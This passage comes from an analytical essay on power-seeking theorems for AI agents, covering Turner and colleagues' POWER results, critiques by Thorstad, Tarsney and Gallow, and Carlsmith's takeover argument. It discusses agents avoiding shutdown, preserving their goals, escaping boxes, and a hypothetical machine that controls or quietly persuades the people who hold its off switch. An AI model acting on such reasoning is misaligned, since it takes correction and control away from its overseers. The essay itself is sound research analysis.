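Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ has a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The entries in each list add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that starts at A has only one possible list, with 10 visits to A. If it starts at J, it has three, each with 1 visit to J and 9 to one of the permanent states. If it starts at J′, it has only one, with 1 visit to J′ and 3 each to B, C and D, because none of its actions changes the odds.

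Each policy produces a list of how many times it visits each state, and the number of different lists is an exact measure of how many options are available. A goal assigns a reward to each state. A policy's value is the number of visits to each state times that state's reward, added up over all states. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

Turner and colleagues ignore lists that are never strictly best for any goal. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two rooms never needs to walk back and forth between them, since staying in the better room is at least as good. An occupancy agent would walk back and forth, because it values variety for its own sake.

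### POWER

Turner and colleagues take their idea of power from a view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most value an agent can get from state $s$ when its reward function is $R$, then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The average is over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

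Suppose the reward at each state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At A, the agent receives A's reward forever, so its POWER is the average value of that reward, 1/2. At J, it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its POWER is 3/4. At J′, it gets the average of three rewards, so its POWER is 1/2 again. These results hold for every discount factor.

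With $n$ permanent states to choose from, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, the same expression as in the chess example. It rises quickly at first and then levels off. Going from one state to three adds 0.25, but going from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.005. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles. So an agent that seeks options as a means to its goals may lose interest in extra ones much sooner than an agent that maximizes empowerment.

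The share of goals for which going right is optimal follows from the same numbers. On a common scale, going left is worth $R(A)$, and going right to J is worth $(1-\gamma)R(J)+\gamma M$, where $M$ is the largest of the three final rewards. Since $R(A)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below any value in that range equals the value itself. The probability that right is better is therefore the average value of going right:

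$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{3\gamma}{4}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

The probability is 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step and 3/4 for a fully far-sighted agent. If the junction is J′, it is 1/2 at every discount factor.

At $\gamma=0.9$, going right is optimal for 72.5% of goals. The occupancy agent with $\beta=0$ went right about 73% of the time at the same discount factor, so the two accounts predict almost the same behaviour for a crowd of agents that each reach the fork once. But on repeated visits to the fork, a single occupancy agent will sometimes go left and sometimes right, while an agent with a fixed goal will nearly always have one best direction. The predictions also differ at the noisy junction, where the occupancy agent still goes right 73% of the time but only half of the goals favour going right.

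### What "most goals" means

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in $\mathcal D$ rewards only A, A has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on choosing a convenient set of goals, so they considered the effect of swapping rewards between states.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. The fork example has six states: the fork itself, the junction J, and A, B, C and D. If the original function gives 1 to A and 0 to the rest, its orbit has six members, one for each state that could receive the 1. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run should go right for three of them (reward at B, C or D) and left for one (reward at A). It has no preference for the other two, because it passes through the fork and J at most once.

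Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which right wins by three to one. They define an action as optimal for "most" reward functions if it never loses such a vote, whichever reward function we start with:

$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R):\text{right is better}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R):\text{left is better}\}\quad\text{for every }R.$$

The definition is the same for probability distributions over reward functions, so it also applies when someone is unsure what an agent wants.

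This definition is demanding because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, but it is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it ignores ties. If one state has a reward of 0 and the others all have a reward of 1, right is better for one member of the orbit, left is better for none, and the agent is indifferent between left and right for the other five.

### The swap

The proof does not require finding the best policy for every goal. Suppose a far-sighted agent should go left because A has a higher reward than B, C or D. Swapping the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward at B, so the agent should now go right. The same swap works for every goal that favours left.

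The swap can't turn two different goals into the same one, because repeating it restores each original. So at least as many goals favour right as favour left. The argument doesn't work in the other direction, because if the highest reward is at C, swapping A and B leaves it there and right is still best.

We could equally have swapped A with C or D, which is why right is the better choice three times as often as left when all the rewards are different. A larger set of options gives more ways to turn a goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger.

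Turner and colleagues generalize this with a containment condition. One set of visit lists contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger one. Their Proposition 6.9, on keeping options open, applies when the lists available after action $a$ contain a copy of those available after action $a'$. For most reward functions, $a$ is then at least as likely to be optimal and leads to at least as much POWER, at every discount factor.

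The proposition has two further conditions, one for each result. The result about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to its starting point after $a'$. The result about optimality requires that the agent cannot reach the states that follow the two actions by starting with a third action. If $a$ also offers a useful list that is not in the copy, its advantage is strict.

The fork doesn't satisfy the containment condition. At $\gamma=0.9$, going left gives 1 discounted visit to the fork and 9 to A, while going right gives 1 to the fork, 0.9 to J and 8.1 to a permanent state. Relabelling the states can't turn one list into the other. If we add a corridor before A, the left-hand list also becomes 1, 0.9 and 8.1. We can then swap the corridor with J and A with B, and the proposition applies.

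Without the corridor, the result can fail for an impatient agent. Suppose $\gamma=0.1$ and the six states receive the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in some order. Of the 720 possible orders, left is better for 384 and right for 336. The difference comes from the orders that put the two highest rewards at A and J. Left is then better whichever of the two rewards is higher, because the agent can stay at A but has to leave J immediately.

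### Dead ends and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 covers the original fork by considering only far-sighted agents. If an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. Going left leads to one such distribution, in which the agent is always at A, and going right leads to three.

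The theorem compares two sets of these distributions. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to do best by ending up in the larger set. The theorem requires that the states in the two sets not appear in any other long-run distribution that could be optimal for some goal. The fork meets this requirement, so going right is optimal for most goals.

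A corollary is that if there are at least three states where an agent could stay forever, far-sighted agents tend not to end up in any particular one of them. For example, a robot might be able to stand still at any point in a room. For most goals, it won't end up at the exact centre, although it may well pass through it.

The result has a stronger consequence for shutdown, which models of this kind often represent as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that does best by ending up in a different state must therefore avoid shutdown altogether.

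Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the maze and the ghosts but remove the usual score. If a ghost is immediately to the player's left, going left kills the player and ends the game on a screen that shows the final position. Going another way leaves thousands of different long-run outcomes within reach. For every reward function that makes the game-over screen best, swapping the rewards of two outcomes produces another that makes one of these other outcomes best. Going another way therefore tends to be better than going left, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the original score and none of them needs to reward survival.

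The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, so it doesn't guarantee that every step toward more POWER is worthwhile. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action keeps three final states available, with POWER 3/4, and another keeps only two of those three, with POWER 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the agent's favourite final state is usually one of the two, and the first action would then be a detour. This can't happen when the two actions lead to entirely separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other.

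### The noisy junction

If J′ replaces J, three futures are still possible on the right, but no conclusion follows from the theorem. The only long-run distribution on the right is one-third each for B, C and D, whereas the agent on the left is certain to be at A, and swapping labels cannot turn that certainty into an even three-way split.

No general verdict is possible, because each direction wins one vote by three to one. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, a far-sighted agent should go right for three members of the orbit, since a one-third chance of the reward is better than none, and left only if the reward is at A. If one state has a reward of 0 and the others 1, the agent should go left for three members of the orbit, to avoid a one-third chance of the bad state, and right only if the bad state is A.

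Having many possible futures is therefore useful for some goals and harmful for others. A gambler hoping for a rare prize would prefer J′, and someone trying to avoid a rare disaster would prefer A. Being able to choose among futures is useful in both cases. The goal-based explanation predicts that agents will seek control, but will seek variety only when it serves their goals. An agent that maximized path entropy would value J and J′ equally.

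### What the derivation takes from physics

The goal-based derivation still needs some facts about the physical world. The most important is that some steps are irreversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, with certainty, their POWER can differ by at most

$$(c-b)(1-\gamma),$$

where every reward lies between $b$ and $c$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent loses little by taking a step it can easily undo.

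By the same reasoning, a robot loses very little POWER by being switched off if it is certain to be running again at the next time step with the same goal and abilities. Shutdown matters in the theorem because the model treats it as permanent. Before applying the theorem to a real robot, an engineer would have to check whether its shutdown is permanent.

Physics helps explain why irreversible steps are common. Vases break much more easily than they reassemble, and dead animals stay dead, as we would expect from the second law of thermodynamics. The proposition on keeping options open suggests that a robot crossing a room should tend not to break a vase straight away, because it could break the vase later but couldn't put it back together. The second law helps explain why the robot couldn't undo the damage, but the robot avoids breaking the vase because its goal may depend on the vase being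 whole.

Irreversibility doesn't have to come from thermodynamics. In Othello, it comes from the rules, which forbid taking back a move. The theorems don't refer to heat or temperature, and they apply equally to video games and physical robots. They also apply in a world without chance, where the causal entropic force vanishes. For example, the goal-based argument at the fork with J needs no randomness.

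The derivation needs an agent that looks ahead. When $\gamma=0$ and all rewards have the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, just as Beal and Smith's chess program played at random when it looked only one move ahead. A gas doesn't look ahead, so the derivation doesn't predict that air molecules will gather in the middle of a room.

What the agent knows also matters. POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy, but as Turner and colleagues point out, nobody has the power to win the lottery just because a winning ticket exists. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, a left-hand branch leads to two final states and a right-hand branch to three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached by only one action, out of more actions than anyone could try.

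With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. If it knows about everything except the two hidden actions, it can choose among three final states, which gives a POWER of 3/4. If it also knows about the hidden actions, it can choose among five, which gives 5/6. Discovering the hidden actions raises the number of known outcomes in the right branch from one to three, while the left branch still has two, so the right branch now offers more options. Because POWER here depends on what the agent knows, the goal-based explanation is consistent with animals walking into concealed pits.

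### POWER and empowerment

At the fork, empowerment and POWER both rank J above A and J′, and the randomness at J′ doesn't raise its score on either measure. Turner and colleagues nevertheless give two arguments that POWER is the better measure for agents in a Markov decision process.

First, a state's empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. In one example, it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount factor and converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

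Their other reason is that empowerment over $n$ steps considers only what the agent can observe at the end of those steps. Suppose a traveller will spend one day on either of two islands and then settle permanently in one of two cities. In the first version, each island has a ferry to a different city, and in the second, both islands have ferries to both cities. The traveller can choose between two places at every horizon, so empowerment is 1 bit in both versions. But in the first version, a traveller who prefers one island and the city it has no ferry to can't have both. With uniform rewards and $\gamma=1/2$, POWER before the trip is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

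Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a modified version of empowerment might fix these problems, perhaps by measuring control over whole sequences of states. POWER, unlike empowerment, also requires someone to choose which reward functions to average over. The voting definition avoids picking one distribution, but only by counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally.

### A theorem about sets of goals

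The result resembles the explanation of an ordinary entropic force, such as the one that crumples a long molecule. At the fork, an agent with an unknown goal tends to go right because right is best for more goals. Both explanations rely on counting, and neither requires the molecule or the agent to want more possibilities.

Counting arrangements helps predict where the molecule is likely to be because heat jostles it from one arrangement to another. No similar process moves an agent through all its possible goals. An engineer, a training process or evolution gives it particular ones, perhaps favouring some kinds over others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that the paper's results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They also leave open when POWER-seeking would disempower other agents, and only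 conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

They proved a theorem about sets of goals, for agents that act optimally in environments with a certain structure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes the same idea with decision trees, Turner and Tadepalli extend it to agents that are not optimal, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the original theorem to criticize it.

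The theorem allows for exceptions, since one goal favours going left for every three that favour going right. If we know that an agent's only reward is at A, we should expect it to go left every time, giving up the other three futures. A force toward higher path entropy would still push it right.

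## How much the derivation proves

Turner and colleagues proved something about most goals, whereas the worry about AI concerns what particular machines will do to people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that lie between the two, each stronger than the last:

1. Goal realization: some things, such as resources or open options, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals.
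2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers goal pursuit from goal realization. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The inference to catastrophic goal pursuit has even less support. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

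A leading argument that AI could take over, by Joe Carlsmith, depends on the strongest claim. He argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects safe agents to be much harder to build than badly aligned ones that still look attractive to use, and some of the badly aligned ones to seek power over people until humanity has lost control. Instrumental convergence supports the last two steps, because if power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a machine no reason to seek it.

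### Do options help with most goals?

The claim that power is useful can be true for an uninteresting reason. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same way that free birthday candles are. Power in the sense of having more options isn't always useful, because a longer menu takes longer to read and neighbours with fewer choices may resent you.

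The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more informative answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives them a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. His only other assumptions about its goals are that no goal is impossible and that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't require a goal to be a sum of rewards collected over time.

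If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, since a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the result its death would bring. So does free information, because an agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't.

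Real choices are rarely like this, because nearly every action closes some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. If the range of lotteries at one position contains a relabelled copy of the range at the other, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first position. Tarsney concludes that the agent is more likely to choose it only when the copy does not touch the edge of the larger range.

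Many pairs of positions fail both tests. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it choose one outcome to raise to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should press the first button to rule that outcome out, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome should press the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses examples of this kind to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

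Goal realization is therefore true for some comparisons and indeterminate for others. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Tarsney supplies one by assuming that agents maximize expected utility, but that is a substantial assumption about future machines.

### How strong is the bias?

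Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if we knew nothing about its desires. Sia gives a score to every way the world could turn out, and we draw each score at random, independently of the others. The scores all have the same average, and each is as likely to be above it by any given amount as below it.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. Each act has a fixed set of possible results, so its expected utility is an average of random scores with fixed weights, and neither act's average is more likely to be higher. This is also why each side of the fork was better under half the goals when chance controlled the junction.

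With three or more acts, Sia leans toward those that leave less to chance, because the score of a single result varies more than an average of several and so is highest more often. Suppose one act has a certain result and each of the other two has equal chances of three different results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the certain act is best about 38% of the time instead of a third. This bias doesn't obviously favour seizing power. Gallow notes that a machine that improves its own mind will find its later choices harder to predict, so the bias may count against self-improvement.

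A bias toward keeping options appears when Sia can choose again later. In Gallow's example, Sia sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and the same distribution of scores for each, Sia should take the first only if it is the favourite, so it waits with probability 90%. The bias is this large because Sia loses nothing by waiting. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and waiting on the first day carries a 20% risk of getting nothing, which scores 0, the probability of waiting falls to 72%. At a 50% risk it falls to 45%, so Sia is more likely to take the first prize than to wait.

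Gallow gives no general figure for the size of the bias, because the size depends on the decision and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions a machine might face. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The same reasoning gives Sia a bias toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. If it cares about its desires as well as the prize, keeping them lets it pick the better-scoring of two outcomes, while changing them leaves it only one, so keeping them is best two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the more general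 claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

Keeping options open can mean risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can either stop and be safe or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Ten of the eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if every plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia plays the first round with probability 10/11.

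That result looks absurd because "safe after three rounds" and "safe at once" are counted as different outcomes. If Sia cares only about whether it ends up alive, pulling the trigger is best for only half of its possible desires. If a living Sia can go on to do many different things, most desires favour stopping. Gallow describes the world in fine detail because a real agent might care how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. But the answer still depends on which futures count as different, as it did in the maze where four exits opened onto one lawn.

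### Who chooses the goals?

Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function once, but designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Thorstad calls the rearrangements "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, no matter how many other arrangements would have favoured something else.

Counting rearrangements would still matter if an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad doubts that it could. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have reversed this. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but makes him little more likely to commit a crime.

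The fork gives a rough idea of what designers would have to achieve. Consider only the four goals that reward a single final state, of which one favours going left and three favour going right. If training makes the left-hand goal $k$ times as likely as each of the others, the agent goes left with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+3}.$$

This is 1/2 when $k=3$ and about 91% when $k=30$. If there were 3,000 final states on the right, as there might be in a game like Pac-Man, $k$ would have to be 3,000 to make the odds even. By this way of counting, designers need great precision to produce an agent that will accept shutdown.

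Thorstad replies that mistakes in training aren't independent. An agent that cares about an old lady won't rob, blackmail or murder her, so the designer doesn't have to remove each behaviour separately. I think he is right that we can learn little from the number of bad outcomes alone. But the same reasoning can work against the designer, since one flaw, such as indifference to whether people consent, could make many bad actions attractive at once. Rearranging rewards can't show whether training produces concern or indifference, because that depends on how training works.

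His other example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of rooms. The agent can move between any two rooms but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as staying out, for most reward functions. Engineers could then make a dangerous machine safe by offering it Dreamland. An intelligent agent seems more likely to notice that the rooms are all alike and value them equally. If so, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state isn't enough to show that the agent will resist it.

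A defender can answer that many goals concern the outside world. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland has, because it can't make paperclips there. That is a good reason to expect this machine to avoid shutdown too, but that reason depends on what the goal is about, and someone has to show that trained machines will have goals of that kind.

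The count can also reflect the designer's choices. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a result by Krakovna and Kramar, who considered only goals compatible with an agent's training. If training never involved shutdown, many goals can fit the agent's behaviour equally well but lead to different responses to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach models the risk better than shuffling all possible rewards, because it excludes goals that training has ruled out. It still needs an assumption about which of the remaining goals training tends to produce, and the result is a mathematical argument rather than an experimental finding.

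### Reward and what agents want

Turner and colleagues assumed a finite set of states and optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli's extension covers "retargetable" decision rules, which produce different choices when someone changes the goal. An agent can be retargetable without being optimal, for example if it samples a few plans and picks the best. But as Clark notes, the result still describes tendencies across sets of goals, not any particular agent.

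Turner later came to doubt a more basic assumption of the 2021 paper, that reward is the agent's goal, and has called it a mistake. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argues that there isn't good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without anyone prompting them toward a large task. Part of his case is that a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily want reward. In the training methods he discusses, the reward controls how strongly each example changes the network, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate question.

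If the goals that machines learn differ from the reward functions used to train them, a theorem that covers most reward functions may not cover most of those goals.

In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one critic pointed out that some programs plan by searching possible futures for the highest reward, so reward, or something close to it, does guide their choices. Another argued that if a system would be dangerous when it learned perfectly, we have no reason to expect the imperfections of real training to make it safe. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds Turner's point reassuring. But the theorem still can't serve as a prediction, because the reply doesn't establish what an imperfectly trained system would want.

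A commenter also asked Turner about much longer training, in which systems that reason at length learn to achieve specific outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might produce broad agency, but he still didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Another commenter observed that developers had already begun using reinforcement learning on models' chains of reasoning, so Turner's reassurance about ordinary language models may apply less and less to the systems people build.

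### From keeping options to taking power

Even an agent that reliably avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to control humanity. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown would help explain why a machine already trying to take over might be difficult to switch off, but not why it started trying.

Gallow adds that removing people may close options. Other agents who think and act for themselves tend to confront us with decisions, so a world without people might give Sia fewer choices. In chess, for example, a player whose opponent has left has no more moves to choose between. But people can also take choices away, for example by switching Sia off. We can't tell from a bias toward options alone which effect is larger.

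One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who would each accept whatever toppings any of the others proposed, so each of them has complete control over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, which is likely if a machine wants something its owners object to.

Suppose an agent considers a bid for control that succeeds with probability $q$. Success would improve its prospects by $g$, failure would worsen them by $\ell$, and the harm done to people costs the agent $c$ by its own values. The bid is worth making only if

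$$qg > (1-q)\ell + c.$$

Instrumental convergence gives a reason to think $g$ is positive. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, $g$ is large and $q$ is close to 1, but $c$ is even larger than $g$.

For some goals, $g$ is tiny. Suppose an agent doesn't mind harming people, has random rewards between 0 and 1 for final states, and can already choose among 100 of those states. The best of the 100 has a reward of about 0.99 on average, so complete control can add only about 0.01. If failure leaves the agent with 0, it should try to take control only when its chance of success is above about 99%. But an agent that wants one outcome in a million probably doesn't have that outcome among its 100. If it would lose nothing it values by failing, it should try however low its chance of success.

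This is why it matters how broad a machine's goals are and how far into the future they reach. A machine that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, in one of Gallow's examples, would only lose time by gathering resources first. A machine that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, for as long as it can, will always have a use for another computer. Carlsmith's claim that power is useful to agents pursuing problematic objectives is most convincing for goals like the second. So the disagreement is partly about what companies will train machines to do, and a company may well want a machine that can run a large project for years.

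Carlsmith also argues that machines may end up with goals their designers didn't intend, as do Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. The reward may be badly specified. In Stuart Russell's example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Or a machine may learn a goal in training that leads it to behave differently in new situations. An agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

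Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they are usually too mild to lead to catastrophe. A machine that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. A machine would want a takeover only if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, it would infect everyone with tumours, and it answered that it wouldn't. That is some evidence against Russell's picture of a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally, but much weaker evidence about how a machine would act on its own, because a system can answer an ethical question correctly without that answer guiding its actions.

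Clark tries to avoid the dispute over how to count goals by deriving the incentive one goal at a time. Suppose a machine expects to achieve an amount $X$ of its goal if people leave it alone. If they override it with probability $p$, and an override would cost it $L$, it can expect to achieve

$$X - pL.$$

Whenever $L$ is positive, the machine does better if $p$ is smaller. This holds for each such goal separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely the goals are.

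However, the conditions are restrictive. The machine must regard its goal as settled and trust its own ability to pursue it. If it thinks people might correct its mistakes, an override may help, in which case $L$ is negative and the machine should want people to keep the power to intervene. Clark also excludes agents whose preferences leave some options unranked. Some researchers have proposed building such agents so that machines won't resist shutdown.

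A machine whose goal is human welfare has a reason not to kill people, but Clark argues that it may still have a reason to control the few who can override it. For example, the machine might serve 1,000 people, two of whom hold the off switch. If everyone's welfare counts equally and nobody else suffers, ruining those two lives reduces total welfare by at most 0.2%. If freedom from interference would let the machine raise total welfare by more than that, controlling the two people would serve its goal. A less brutal method, such as quietly persuading them never to use the switch, might not reduce welfare at all.

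But the machine can gain at most $pL$, the probability of an override times the loss it would cause the machine. If the machine expects an override with a probability of 1%, removing that possibility can't be worth more than 1% of that loss. It might get most of that benefit by obeying or by making itself indispensable, at far less risk than by seizing control. Clark leaves the choice between these to a comparison of their drawbacks and concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". So the derivation doesn't depend on how goals are distributed, but it also doesn't show that a machine with goals will pursue them in catastrophic ways.

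Tarsney thinks the gap is narrowest for a machine with a good chance of nearly complete control, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That much control is at least as good as almost any alternative, whatever the agent wants, so the difficulty of ranking different kinds of power mostly disappears. Such a machine would still not seek control if its prospects were already excellent or the attempt had severe downsides. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for that much control, he expects instrumental convergence to predict much less. He also points out that concern doesn't require a precise prediction, since an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to justify it.

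### Does any of this help the physical explanation?

Even if the argument from goals proves less than its supporters hoped, that does little to help the physical explanation, because most of these objections count at least as much against a law of open futures. Both explanations need a way to decide which futures are distinct, and Dreamland shows that this is a bigger problem for the physical one. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, but a force toward higher path entropy would draw it in if there were enough rooms, because moving at random among thousands of identical rooms produces a great variety of paths.

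Thorstad's bank example is just as much a problem for the physical explanation. People leave the money in the bank because they value other things. If all behaviour came from a drive to keep futures open, the only good reason not to rob a bank would be the risk of losing future options, and someone sure of getting away with it would not have that reason.

A defender of the physical-law view could still reasonably argue that if animals and machines keep their options open far more than their goals can explain, something besides goals must be responsible. To support this, they would need to show cases in which agents gave up things they wanted for options they had no use for, and to rule out that evolution or training had given those agents a liking for options.

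## What each view predicts about trained AI

Trained AI systems are useful for testing these explanations because researchers can copy a system, retrain it or give it a different goal, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. But a test favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. Nearly every explanation predicts that a machine in the middle of a long task will resist being switched off, so observing this resistance is only weak evidence for any one of them.

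### Boxes and self-improvement

In his interview with io9, Wissner-Gross said that AI systems "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they can't affect the outside world. He added that one might even redefine general AI as the result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed.

On that definition the prediction can't fail, because a system that stayed in its box wouldn't count as intelligent. To test it, researchers need a separate measure of intelligence, such as performance on engineering problems. The view then predicts that capable systems will try to get out whatever their task is, while the goal-based explanation predicts that they will try only if something outside would help. An experimenter could give two copies of a system the same task in two boxes, one of which lacks a file that the task requires. Both copies should try to leave if the system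 opposes confinement itself, but only the copy without the file should try if options are a means to finishing the task. The copy with the file must be able to finish and check the task inside the box, since an open-ended goal would give that copy a use for the outside world too.

Wissner-Gross's own example fits both views. In an early version of the balancing simulation, an agent on a pogo stick found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation, and he compared this to an AI breaking out of a box. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that agents trained on ordinary rewards also exploit bugs in their simulators. An agent will exploit a bug that raises its score, whatever the score measures.

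His comparison with the board game Go fits the goal-based explanation better than his own. He said that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins, which means they count wins rather than all possible futures. If a programmer set the same program to lose, it would search the same futures but pick very different moves.

The other prediction is about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Wissner-Gross pictures each rewrite as a step through the space of possible programs, and thinks it "conceivable" that maximizing future possibilities is a fixed point, a program at which the rewriting settles. But there could be many fixed points, since a program whose goal is to compute digits of pi, and which keeps that goal each time it improves itself, also settles. His view makes a distinct prediction only if programs that start with different goals end up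 with the same one. Bostrom's account predicts that they will become better at keeping options open but still have different goals. One could tell these outcomes apart by offering the improved programs a choice between achieving their original goals and having a wider range of options that they couldn't use to achieve those goals.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 theorems for agents that act optimally, and left trained agents to later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes in settings, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings can switch its decision from the first set to the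 second.

The proof relies on the same kind of swap as the 2021 theorems. If Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, every setting that makes a maximizer choose death has two variants, one for each fruit, that make it choose survival. In general, suppose that every setting that favours set $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour set $B$, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then in every orbit,

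$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}.$$

Very little of this depends on intelligence. A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets the condition, since it survives two times in three whatever the settings. A program that always chooses death doesn't meet it, because no setting changes its decision. Picking an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a system that acts at random will keep its options open.

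Whether a procedure keeps its options open also depends on what its settings can change. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A procedure that attaches rewards to first actions will choose a fatal one under most settings. A procedure that attaches rewards to what happens later will keep its options open by climbing down under most settings, because nearly everything else in the game lies beyond the ladder.

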